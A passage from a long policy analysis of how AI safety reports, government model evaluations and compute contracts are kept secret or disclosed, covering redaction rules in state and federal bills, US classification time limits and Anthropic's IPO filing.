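The very largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and revenue above $5 billion over three years, must also hire a government-licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months. The public version of its report may leave out only what is "reasonably necessary" to protect the usual interests or personal privacy. The developer and the evaluator both keep the full report and its supporting material for at least five years, and the Under Secretary and the Attorney General can demand them.

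The bill creates a way to contest redactions in these reports. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days of a request and may read the full text in private. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no such procedure. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the Under Secretary finds against the developer, although breaking the publication rules can cost up to $1 million a day.

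Members of the public cannot start a review, and the bill exempts the evaluators' reports from the Freedom of Information Act indefinitely. This exemption covers only the part of the bill on licensed evaluators. Only the Act's ordinary exemptions would protect the unredacted versions of developers' own publications, so a repeat request for them might succeed once a trade secret has lost its value.

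### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been offering members of Congress its own draft bill. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices and would revise the wording on overriding state law. His statement appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The bill was then a discussion draft, well behind the FRONTIER Act in the legislative process.

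Anthropic's draft AI safety bill represents the proposals in its June *Advanced AI Framework*, a spokesperson told Reuters (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). In the framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes letting developers redact trade secrets, information that would materially compromise public safety, model security or national security, and anything the law requires them to withhold. Developers should redact only as necessary and note the nature of each redaction. The passage on redactions does not require a justification, although SB 53 does, and it sets no retention period or expiry date. Incident reports would stay exempt from public-records laws.

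An independent evaluator would do most of the checking. It would read the unredacted risk report and publish a review covering whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. METR did something close to this voluntarily for Anthropic in October 2025. The evaluator could not disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but would otherwise be largely free to publish concerns.

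The framework also proposes a test for whether a public risk report omits too much. A reader should be able to "reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with all the developer's information. Anthropic's own August report had a mixed result, because METR read the private version and supported the overall conclusion but not the public account of how fast research was accelerating. The pace of acceleration affects how long the conclusion will remain true.

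The draft bill may differ from the framework on these points. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes reactions from experts who disagreed about the draft's merits. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought its provisions on auditors' access to information were better than the FRONTIER Act's. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, found the draft weaker than the June framework and in places weaker than existing state law. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. If a federal law overrode those rules without setting its own retention period, developers could lose the only duty that now requires them to keep redacted text.

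### Can anyone contest a trade secret?

Two weeks before California enacted SB 53, Julius Hattingh argued in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Lawfare, 2025) that bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois gave developers too much freedom to redact. He noted that trade secrets can include knowledge of which research ideas failed, and perhaps even the fact that a model has gained a certain ability.

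Hattingh saw two immediate dangers. The first is that a genuine trade secret may also be vital to judging a model's safety. In his hypothetical example, competitors could copy a new testing method if they knew its basic idea, so a developer could lawfully redact the entire description. The second is that a developer's claim to a trade secret may be doubtful. Often only a court case settles whether something is a trade secret, and the bills set out no procedure for contesting a developer's claim, so in practice every redaction would stand.

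The final laws give states weaker access to unredacted versions than the bills Hattingh criticised. He noted that New York's Attorney General and homeland security division could at least ask for these versions, though they were not required to ask and had no instructions for what to do next. The 2026 amendment removed that power, and California's law never included it.

The California and New York laws allow only necessary redactions, and both penalise a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California; in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An attorney general could argue in court that an over-redacted framework does not comply. This gives the states a way to challenge redactions, but a fairly weak one, because the attorney general would have to suspect a bad redaction without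 having read the text.

California's whistleblower rules help expose improper redactions. A developer may not prevent employees who handle critical safety risks from telling the Attorney General about a suspected violation of the law, and one of those employees might know that a passage marked as a trade secret is really an embarrassing test result. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

Some critics think the laws protect trade secrets too little. Andrea Martinez, writing in the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that SB 53 allows redactions only in published documents, although developers often hold other companies' information under nondisclosure agreements. Reports sent to the state are exempt from public-records requests, which partly addresses this concern, but California may pass incident reports to other agencies and the federal government. NetChoice, an industry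 group, raised a similar objection to an earlier draft of the federal bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, as warning that audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk.

Hattingh proposed an exception that would stop developers from using trade secrecy to withhold what the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk. Hattingh also proposed a procedure in which the attorney general examines each claim and hears from the company before the corrected version is published. The FRONTIER Act adopts a version of the procedure for the largest developers' assessment reports, but not the exception. The Under Secretary would check only whether a redaction fits the permitted grounds, so a real trade secret could stay hidden however important it was. Anthropic's test of whether readers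 could reach a similar conclusion is closer to a public-interest exception, but the framework still lists trade secrets as a ground for redaction without qualification.

The Fifth Amendment matters for any expiry date on confidentiality, because US law treats trade secrets as property and the government must pay compensation when it takes property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court considered pesticide data that Monsanto had given to a federal agency. The court held that publishing data submitted under a promise of secrecy would be a taking, because the company reasonably expected it to stay secret. Publishing data submitted later, when the law no longer made that promise, would not be a taking. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists without any explicit promise, because US law had traditionally let companies keep them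 secret.

Hattingh warns that unlimited protection for AI trade secrets now could create the same expectation. Neither of his proposals involves a time limit, but his reasoning also applies to time limits. If a legislature decided in 2030 to publish old redactions, developers would have a stronger legal challenge over text they removed in 2026 than over text they removed after the new rule. Announcing an expiry date before developers redact the text would avoid much of that difficulty. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 without an expiry date for redactions, so developers may already be forming this expectation.

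### Retention and confidentiality periods compared

| Rule and document | Retention period | Who can see the unredacted version | When confidentiality ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, published documents | 5 years, start not stated | No access clause | No date |
| RAISE Act as amended, published documents | 5 years, start not stated | No access clause | No date, though the state office may add publication rules |
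| EU code, model documentation | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market | AI Office | No date; authorities delete their copies when no longer needed |
| EU code, serious incident records | At least 5 years | AI Office | No date |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), developers' publications | At least 5 years from publication | Under Secretary | No date for redactions; a deferred model report comes out at the first non-confidential release |
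| FRONTIER Act (bill), annual audits | Deployment plus 5 years | Auditor; government access unclear | No date |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), licensed evaluators' reports | At least 5 years from completion | Under Secretary and Attorney General | No date |
| Anthropic's June framework, risk reports | None proposed | Independent evaluator | No date |

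## How long can governments keep AI test results secret?

State AI safety laws deal with text that developers remove from their own documents. Governments also test models themselves, and in 2026 the US government stopped publishing the results. In the United States, a document's classification has an expiry date, but officials can also withhold a document without classifying it, and then no date applies.

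### The US halt on publishing model assessments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main US government body that tests AI models before release. It used to publish some of its findings, including a September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented a new executive order, according to the Wall Street Journal story *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, republished by Hindustan Times. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who had pushed for model testing to give more weight to security. CAISI kept testing models for the government's own use.

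The halt was therefore supposed to last until the order was implemented. The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a system for examining models before release, and the White House announced on 3 August that it had finished. Publication did not resume, and members of Congress began asking about the missing reports that month. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, found that the centre still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent leader. By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Officials could argue that they are still implementing the order, since nobody defined in advance what would count as finishing.

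Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others think the closer connection could bring the centre more money. If the critics are right, releasing the reports later would only partly solve the problem, because officials would already have softened them.

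The UK AI Security Institute tests models from the same companies, and more of its work reaches the public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that others can run similar tests. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes the institute's work with a research coalition to let outsiders repeat published tests.

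Money explains some of the difference. According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. But CAISI was already publishing on its small budget and stopped because officials told it to. The British arrangement also has limits. The institute has no regulatory powers, so it probably needs the companies' goodwill to see unreleased models, and developers decide what goes into their own system cards.

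### The secret framework for testing models before release

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. This access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, and the order sets no end date for them. The order describes the measuring process as classified, but not the framework.

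When the White House announced that the framework was complete, an official would not tell reporters what was in it. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but added, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had asked four agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September.

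The complaint argues that an ordinary lawsuit would take too long. New models come out every few weeks or months, and each one goes through the process under rules that outsiders can't see. Several rounds of decisions would have passed by the time the lawsuit ended, and the information might no longer be useful. Congress also had a deadline, because legal protections that support GOLD EAGLE, a related programme for sharing information about software flaws, were due to lapse on 30 September, or on 11 December if a Senate bill passed.

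The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models worldwide, giving it 90 minutes to comply. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen 2026), written on behalf of Protect Democracy, argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can sell their products and to whom. If so, the framework works much like a regulation, which the US government would normally have to publish.

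The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy was quick to hand over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reproduced the first of them, which were almost entirely greyed out and revealed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussion. The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office replied on behalf of all four agencies, withholding every one of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld records:

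- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority
- 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of 6 November.

One of the government's legal grounds is the privilege for agencies' internal deliberations, which since 2016 has not covered records more than 25 years old. The framework would lose that protection in 2051. Other grounds, such as the protection of companies' confidential information, have no such cut-off.

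The claim of national security is harder to understand. In August an official called the framework unclassified, but in October the cyber director's office wrote that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and invoked the exemption for classified information. The first official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the document in between. Executive Order 13526, the main US rule on classifying information, allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under the direction of the agency's most senior officials.

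If the framework is classified, it must carry a date or event on which the classification ends. Unclassified documents don't need this marking, and the separate US programme for sensitive unclassified information sets rules for labelling and storing it but no default expiry date. Protect Democracy might therefore find it easier to work out when the framework will become public if the government can show that it is classified.

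A column in Semafor makes a case for some secrecy, though it concedes that secret tests for cars or medicines would not inspire confidence. It argues that the framework's practical use is to give the government a head start in learning what new models can do, including in cyberattack and defence, and that a government would want to keep this knowledge private anyway. This reason for secrecy probably won't last long, because the head start ends once a developer releases the model to everyone or a foreign rival matches it.

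### How US classification sets time limits

Executive Order 13526 sets the time limit at the moment of classification. Only certain officials can make the original decision that information is secret. There were 1,661 of them in fiscal year 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). (The office, part of the National Archives, oversees the classification system.) The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause and then work through these steps:

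1. Choose a specific date or event for declassification, based on how long the information will stay sensitive.
2. If no earlier date or event is possible, mark the information for declassification in 10 years.
3. If it will stay sensitive for longer than that, choose a date up to 25 years away.

When officials first classify information, they can set a period longer than 25 years only for the identities of human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. They can extend a shorter period later, but normally only up to the 25-year limit. The order states that "no information may remain classified indefinitely".

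Anyone who later copies or summarises the secret in a new document must carry over its declassification date. This is called derivative classification. Far more people can do it than can set the original date, because it generally requires only a security clearance, so a mistake in the original date can spread to many other documents.

Historical records are automatically declassified after 25 years, but agencies can exempt specific information in nine categories, such as code-breaking, war plans still in effect and weapons technology still in use. Agencies need approval from the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the main security departments and the National Archives. Most exempted records are declassified after 50 years. Records on human sources and weapon designs can stay classified for up to 75 years, and an agency that wants to keep them secret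 longer must ask the panel again.

Members of the public who ask for an earlier review and get a refusal can appeal within the agency and then to the panel.

The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide law-breaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person, organisation or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If a government test showed that an agency had cleared a dangerous model for release, the agency could not lawfully classify the result to protect its own reputation or the developer's. The rule is hard to enforce because an embarrassing test result will often contain sensitive information, which an official can cite as the reason for classifying it.

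### Can the government classify a developer's own evaluation?

The US government mostly cannot classify the results when a company pays for a test of its own model and writes up the findings. The current executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. The company's results meet none of these conditions, even if they would interest foreign intelligence services. President Carter's 1978 order explicitly barred the government from classifying the product of private research unless the research drew on classified information or the government acquired a proprietary interest in the product.

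Several kinds of AI evaluation fall within the order. A test that a government body runs is the government's own information, even though a company owns the model, and so is a test that a contractor runs for an agency. Officials would still have to show that disclosure could damage national security and that the subject fits one of the order's categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security.

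The hardest case is a private document that contains classified government results. Under the June 2026 order, agencies may share the results of the classified hacking tests with developers. A developer that included such a score in its risk report could not publish that passage, because the score is classified, but it could still publish its own tests of the same ability. If developers came to rely on the government's tests and stopped running their own, more of the evidence about hacking would become classified, even though no one had classified a private document.

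Contracts can also keep information secret, with fewer safeguards than classification. A nondisclosure agreement that a developer signs to take part in the voluntary framework can cover unclassified information. The agreement needs no original classification authority, no description of the damage disclosure would cause and no end date, and the appeals panel has no authority over it.

### Secrecy with no end date and secrecy renewed every year

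Two older US laws do reach private information, and they treat time in opposite ways.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the material for them and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment someone produces it, without any official's decision, so people often call it "born secret". Executive Order 13526 does not override the Act, so the 25-year rule does not apply. The secrecy lasts until the Department of Energy decides that publication would pose no undue risk.

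The government has long held that the category includes information from private sources. In 2001 the department classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed. The courts have never fully settled how far this power goes. In 1979 the government won an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after others published similar information.

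When a model is tested on whether it could help someone design a nuclear weapon, a transcript of its correct answers could itself be Restricted Data. That part of the evaluation might stay secret permanently, whatever date a developer or legislature chose for releasing the rest.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers patent applications, including those of private inventors who have never worked for the government. If a defence agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep it secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts one year, and the patent office must renew it for another year if the agency decides that the national interest still requires secrecy. There is no limit on the number of renewals. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for their losses.

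On paper this is one of the strictest designs anywhere, because secrecy ends every year unless an agency acts, but in practice few orders are lifted. In fiscal year 2018 the patent office issued 85 new secrecy orders and rescinded 77, leaving 5,792 in force at the end of the year. Those 77 were about 1.3% of the orders in force when the year began, and more than were rescinded in any of the previous four years. By 2022 the total had passed 6,000. Some of these inventions are surely still dangerous to publish. But an agency can renew an order without publishing its reasons, and nobody outside government checks them, so it has little reason to look for orders it could lift.

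British government departments must transfer the records they select for permanent preservation to the National Archives, or another approved archive, within 20 years of creating them. The government phased in this limit between 2013 and 2022, reducing it from 30 years. The public can't necessarily read a record once it has been transferred. Some exemptions in freedom-of-information law, such as the one for policy advice, expire when the record is 20 years old, but the exemption for national security does not. Departments can also keep sensitive records for longer with ministerial approval.

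The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the rule covers its files. A test report from 2026 that it selected for preservation would be due at the archives by 2046. Because of that delay, the institute's current publications matter much more than any files released later under the rule.

| System | What it covers | First period | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
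| Executive Order 13526 | Information the US government owns, controls or has others produce | A chosen date or event; otherwise 10 years, normally 25 at most | Classification ends |
| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapons and materials, whoever produced the information | No set period | Secrecy continues |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applications, including private ones | One year | Secrecy ends |
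| UK public records | Records selected for preservation | Up to 20 years | The record goes to an archive and opens unless an exemption applies |

### How well the time limits work

Officials can choose short secrecy periods when the rules require them to choose one. In fiscal year 2011, US agencies set a period of ten years or less in 70% of their original classification decisions, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). The figure is old and excludes the much larger number of documents that repeat information already classified.

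More recent inspections found careless use of the dates. In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine of the guides staff use to decide what to classify and for how long. Eight had deficiencies, including one that failed to specify dates or events properly. The office also checked 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common problem was a missing list of sources, but some documents had the wrong classification period. The 34% figure covers marking errors and doesn't measure how many of the documents should have been secret.

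Estimates of overclassification come mainly from people with long experience of the system. Two such estimates from 2004 were not based on random samples. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that perhaps half of all classification was excessive, and Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified.

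The appeals panel's decisions are harder evidence. In fiscal year 2024 the panel reviewed 33 documents that agencies had refused to release in full. It declassified 20 completely and 6 in part, and upheld the agencies on 7. So a panel made up largely of security departments found that agencies had withheld too much in nearly four-fifths of cases. These cases aren't a representative sample either. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) examines how a small group of researchers dominates the appeals, and these researchers presumably pick documents they have a good chance of getting.

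The panel decided 14 appeals in the year and had about 1,200 waiting, which would take about 86 years to decide at that rate. It also closed 44 appeals without a decision and received 34 new ones, so the queue shrank by 24. One of the appeals it decided, with a case number from 2014, concerned papers on US involvement in Laos in 1961. Agencies had kept the papers entirely secret, and the panel released all of them more than 60 years after the events. LLRX reports that most appeals take many years and that appellants have little idea when a decision will come. It recommends requiring agencies to treat the panel's decisions as precedents and penalising agencies that are slow to hand over records.

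Automatic declassification also takes a lot of work. Agencies review old records before the deadline to find passages that qualify for an exemption, and in fiscal year 2024 this took the equivalent of 390 full-time staff. When several agencies have an interest in a document, each may review it in turn. AI is reducing some of this work. By June 2024 the State Department had used it to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables for declassification, a volume it said people could no longer handle alone.

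Even famous records with fixed deadlines come out late. A 1992 law required the government to release all its records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017 unless the president certified that continued secrecy was necessary. Presidents Trump and Biden both postponed releases, and thousands of pages became fully public only in March 2025. The records of the September 11 commission are now approaching a 25-year deadline. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists a 7,000-word summary of intelligence briefings and 17 interview transcripts that are still classified, against the commission's wishes. The board, which advises the president and Congress, sees the difficulty of releasing them as a sign of wider deficiencies in the system.

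Agencies had until the end of 2020 to adopt a policy for handling sensitive unclassified information. By September 2024 only half had done so, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to take until December 2029.

### What AI rules could take from state secrecy

The part of the American system most worth copying is setting a date or event at the start for secrecy to end. A developer redacting a risk report could do this in a few minutes for each passage. The developer can also judge better at that point how long a secret will last than a stranger could years later.

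The exemptions could carry over as well. Weapon designs can stay secret for longer than 25 years without delaying the release of the rest of the archive. In an AI safety report, instructions for making a pathogen could stay secret for a very long time, while the surrounding scores, methods and conclusions were released after a short period. This only works if the author marks each passage separately, as US classifiers are supposed to do.

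The periods themselves don't suit AI test results. The default for a US state secret is ten years, and in 2016 no large language model existed in anything like its present form. If the government classified a model's test results for ten years in 2026, they would come out in 2036, long after developers had withdrawn the model. Protect Democracy's estimate of weeks makes sense for rules that the government is applying to new models, but it would be too short for a flaw that engineers haven't fixed.

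Some of the reasons for the backlogs are also peculiar to governments. US agencies have to deal with decades of paper and enormous numbers of emails and cables, whereas the leading AI developers together publish perhaps a few dozen major safety reports a year, and a small team could look at every redaction in them. But delays caused by information having several owners are likely to recur. A passage in a risk report might concern a chip supplier, an outside evaluator and a government agency as well as the developer, and if each could block its release, it would probably stay secret until the last of them agreed.

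The ban on secrecy for bad motives needs rewriting before it can apply to companies. A government should not use secrecy to restrain competition, but trade-secret law allows a company to hide a training method from its rivals. The ban on hiding error and embarrassment could apply to both governments and companies. METR's dispute with Anthropic over the survey of 16 staff shows how hard that ban would be to enforce, because a company can leave an awkward fact out of a report without giving a reason.

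Secrecy under the patent system expires each year unless renewed, but very few inventions have been released because the agency that wants the secrecy can renew it without convincing anyone else. Under the classification order, an agency that wants to keep information secret past 25 years must persuade a panel with members from other departments. That panel has often disagreed with agencies in the cases it has had time to review. An AI rule with short secrecy periods that agencies can renew on their own could easily release as little as the patent system has. Longer periods that only an outside body can extend might release more, provided that the body has enough staff to decide within months.

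## How much of a private compute contract becomes public?

Classification rules rarely apply to contracts between AI developers and private suppliers of computing power. Securities law applies more often, because a company that offers shares to the public has to describe its large obligations and file some of the related contracts. Anthropic did this in October 2026. Its documents reveal a great deal about its spending commitments but much less about the chips the money will buy.

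### What a compute contract fixes

The parties to a large contract may measure capacity in chips, machines or electrical power. The supplier usually delivers it in stages, as buildings and power lines become ready, so each stage has its own date.

According to Mint, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 under its contract with Amazon's cloud business. If Anthropic spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference. It can end the contract early only if Amazon commits a material breach.

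A priority clause determines which customer gets working machines first when there aren't enough. A security clause covers who may enter the building, who may touch the servers and how quickly the supplier must report a break-in. The security clause matters for safety because the developer's model weights are stored on the supplier's premises, but publishing its details could help a thief.

Even a full compute contract, with capacity and delivery dates, would show only what a developer could train and when, not whether it will use the chips for training. Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool for all purposes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, but Anthropic does not disclose how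 it decides the split.

Minimum payments matter because they continue even if the developer slows down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic has $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases falling due in the year to September 2027. That is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue, so the company has a strong reason to release its next models on time.

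The pressure is probably weaker than those figures suggest, at least for now. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September. Anthropic also has more customer demand than it can serve, so if it paused training it could use the chips to run existing models.

Suppliers can also have leverage. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, invest in it, sell its models and compete with it. Sales through their cloud services brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* quotes the company's warning to investors that these firms have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". So three of Anthropic's main competitors already know part of what a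 redaction would hide from the public. Each knows only its own contract, though, so Anthropic still has reason to keep Google's price from Amazon.

Unit prices, interest rates and the terms on which a loan converts into shares mainly concern rivals and investors. Prices also have some bearing on safety, because anyone who knows the total payment and the unit price can calculate the capacity. A company that wants to hide its capacity therefore has to hide its prices too.

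### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its registration statement, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. US rules allow this if the company makes the filing public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Anthropic published the filing on 26 October and gave a price range on 10 November, 15 days later. The draft's confidentiality therefore ended with a trigger event, after less than five months.

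Reporters had already seen a version of the filing. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, published on 29 September, reported that the company planned to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that about 80% of this was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. After the public filing, MarketWatch estimated a total of up to $807 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* attributes the same figure to a tally by The New York Times. The table compares the amounts Reuters reported with those Tom's Hardware took from the public filing.

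| Supplier | Draft seen by Reuters ($ billion) | Filing of 26 October ($ billion) | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, leased chips | 161.2 | 161.2 | Only after a default |
| Google, cloud | At least 111.1 | At least 114.5 | Only after Google's uncured breach |
| Amazon, cloud | At least 110 | At least 110 | Only after Amazon's uncured breach |
| Microsoft, cloud | 31.4 | At least 44.9 | After a breach, or for undelivered stages |
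| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to 84.5 | Up to 120.5 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| AMD, chips | More than 20 | More than 20 | Only after AMD's uncured breach |
| Nscale | Not listed | Up to 44.6 | In limited cases |
| Lambda | Not listed | About 41.3 | Partly |
| Google and others, further chips | Not listed | 125–150 (estimate) | Not stated |
| Sum | About 518 | About 782–807 | |

The amounts in the draft add up to Reuters' total. The first four come to $413.7 billion, or 80%, the share Reuters described as fixed. The top of the October range is $289 billion higher. Just over half of that is Anthropic's estimate for further Google-designed chips, for which it had made no fixed promise. Nscale and Lambda account for another $86 billion, and larger contracts with existing suppliers for the remaining $53 billion.

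Both sums combine minimums ("at least"), maximums ("up to") and a forecast (the further Google chips). An assessment of how hard it would be for Anthropic to stop should count only the minimums, but an estimate of how much computing power it might have in 2029 should count nearly everything.

Anthropic did not publish its own total on 26 October. It had left the figure blank, although IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* described it as redacted. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* found that the whole table of contractual obligations had been blank since June, through five confidential amendments. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

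A company has to fill in any blanks in its main financial figures before it can sell shares, whereas a redaction can stay. Anthropic filled in the table a week later in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports the new total as $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. By 10 November it had risen to $900.9 billion. According to Anthropic (2026), the registration took effect on 18 November, so investors had the total for just over two weeks before the sale.

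The $895.4 billion is larger than the journalists' estimates even though it leaves out some of what they counted. National Law Review notes that the figure excludes $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under agreements with no fixed dollar amount. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. That leaves about 76% firm, close to the share in the September draft.

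The seven suppliers with stated dollar commitments account for about $644 billion, counting Google's at the amended minimum of $121.3 billion. That leaves roughly $250 billion. Some of it may be interest, or rent on the $63 billion of Broadcom equipment that a new company, financed by banks and the investment firm Blackstone, will buy and lease to Anthropic. Much of the rest probably belongs to smaller contracts. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Anthropic has signed dozens of these, with suppliers that include former cryptocurrency miners and data-centre start-ups. Outsiders therefore know the size of the remainder, which is more than a quarter of all the commitments, but cannot match it to suppliers.

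The $895.4 billion total runs to 2045, so it is of little use for judging the next training run. The near-term amounts are more informative, and about half of the total falls due before the end of 2030. Muppidi and Huang also report that Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. This capacity figure is probably the most useful number for a regulator. It covers the whole company, so it can be public without exposing any supplier's terms.

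### What the filed contracts show and omit

The October filing came with 33 exhibits, including charters, pay plans and contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found large parts of the commercial agreements redacted. Each redaction is marked with three asterisks in square brackets and a reference to the rule that permits it.

The agreement with Broadcom, which supplies Google-designed chips, shows how much of a contract can remain readable. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of chip rent in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. UA.News reports that the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and that Broadcom may then convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. These terms make slow growth expensive,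 the kind of commercial pressure that matters for safety.

Readers learn less about how Google and Amazon are financing Anthropic. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, but the targets are redacted. Amazon has agreed to lend up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity, but Anthropic redacted the capacity units. Without these figures, the public can't tell how fast Anthropic has to grow. Anthropic also redacted the price per "pod", a large cluster of chips.

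The cloud contracts are a bigger gap in the public record. Rijo's account of the exhibits lists financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google and one chip lease, but no contract for cloud services. The public therefore knows about the agreements under which Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft more than $270 billion only from Anthropic's description, and any clauses on priority and security remain entirely private.

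A possible reason is that US rules don't generally require a company to file contracts made in the ordinary course of business, even big ones, unless the business substantially depends on them. Renting computers is ordinary business for an AI developer, and Anthropic has several suppliers. But it told investors that its place at the frontier is "substantially dependent on our ability to secure compute". Its lawyers could reply that this describes computing power in general and not any single contract, and they may well be right. Having more suppliers makes it easier for a developer to keep every contract out of the public file.

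Suppliers also have disclosure duties, which can end a developer's secrecy early. SpaceX filed a registration statement so that it could sell shares, and Willison (2026) quoted it in May, five months before Anthropic's became public. It stated that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either side could leave with 90 days' notice. By October, the monthly payment at full delivery had grown to about $3.1 billion. Once the initial periods are over, SpaceX, a rival developer, could therefore end one of Anthropic's largest supply contracts with three months' notice.

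### The CoreWeave–OpenAI agreement

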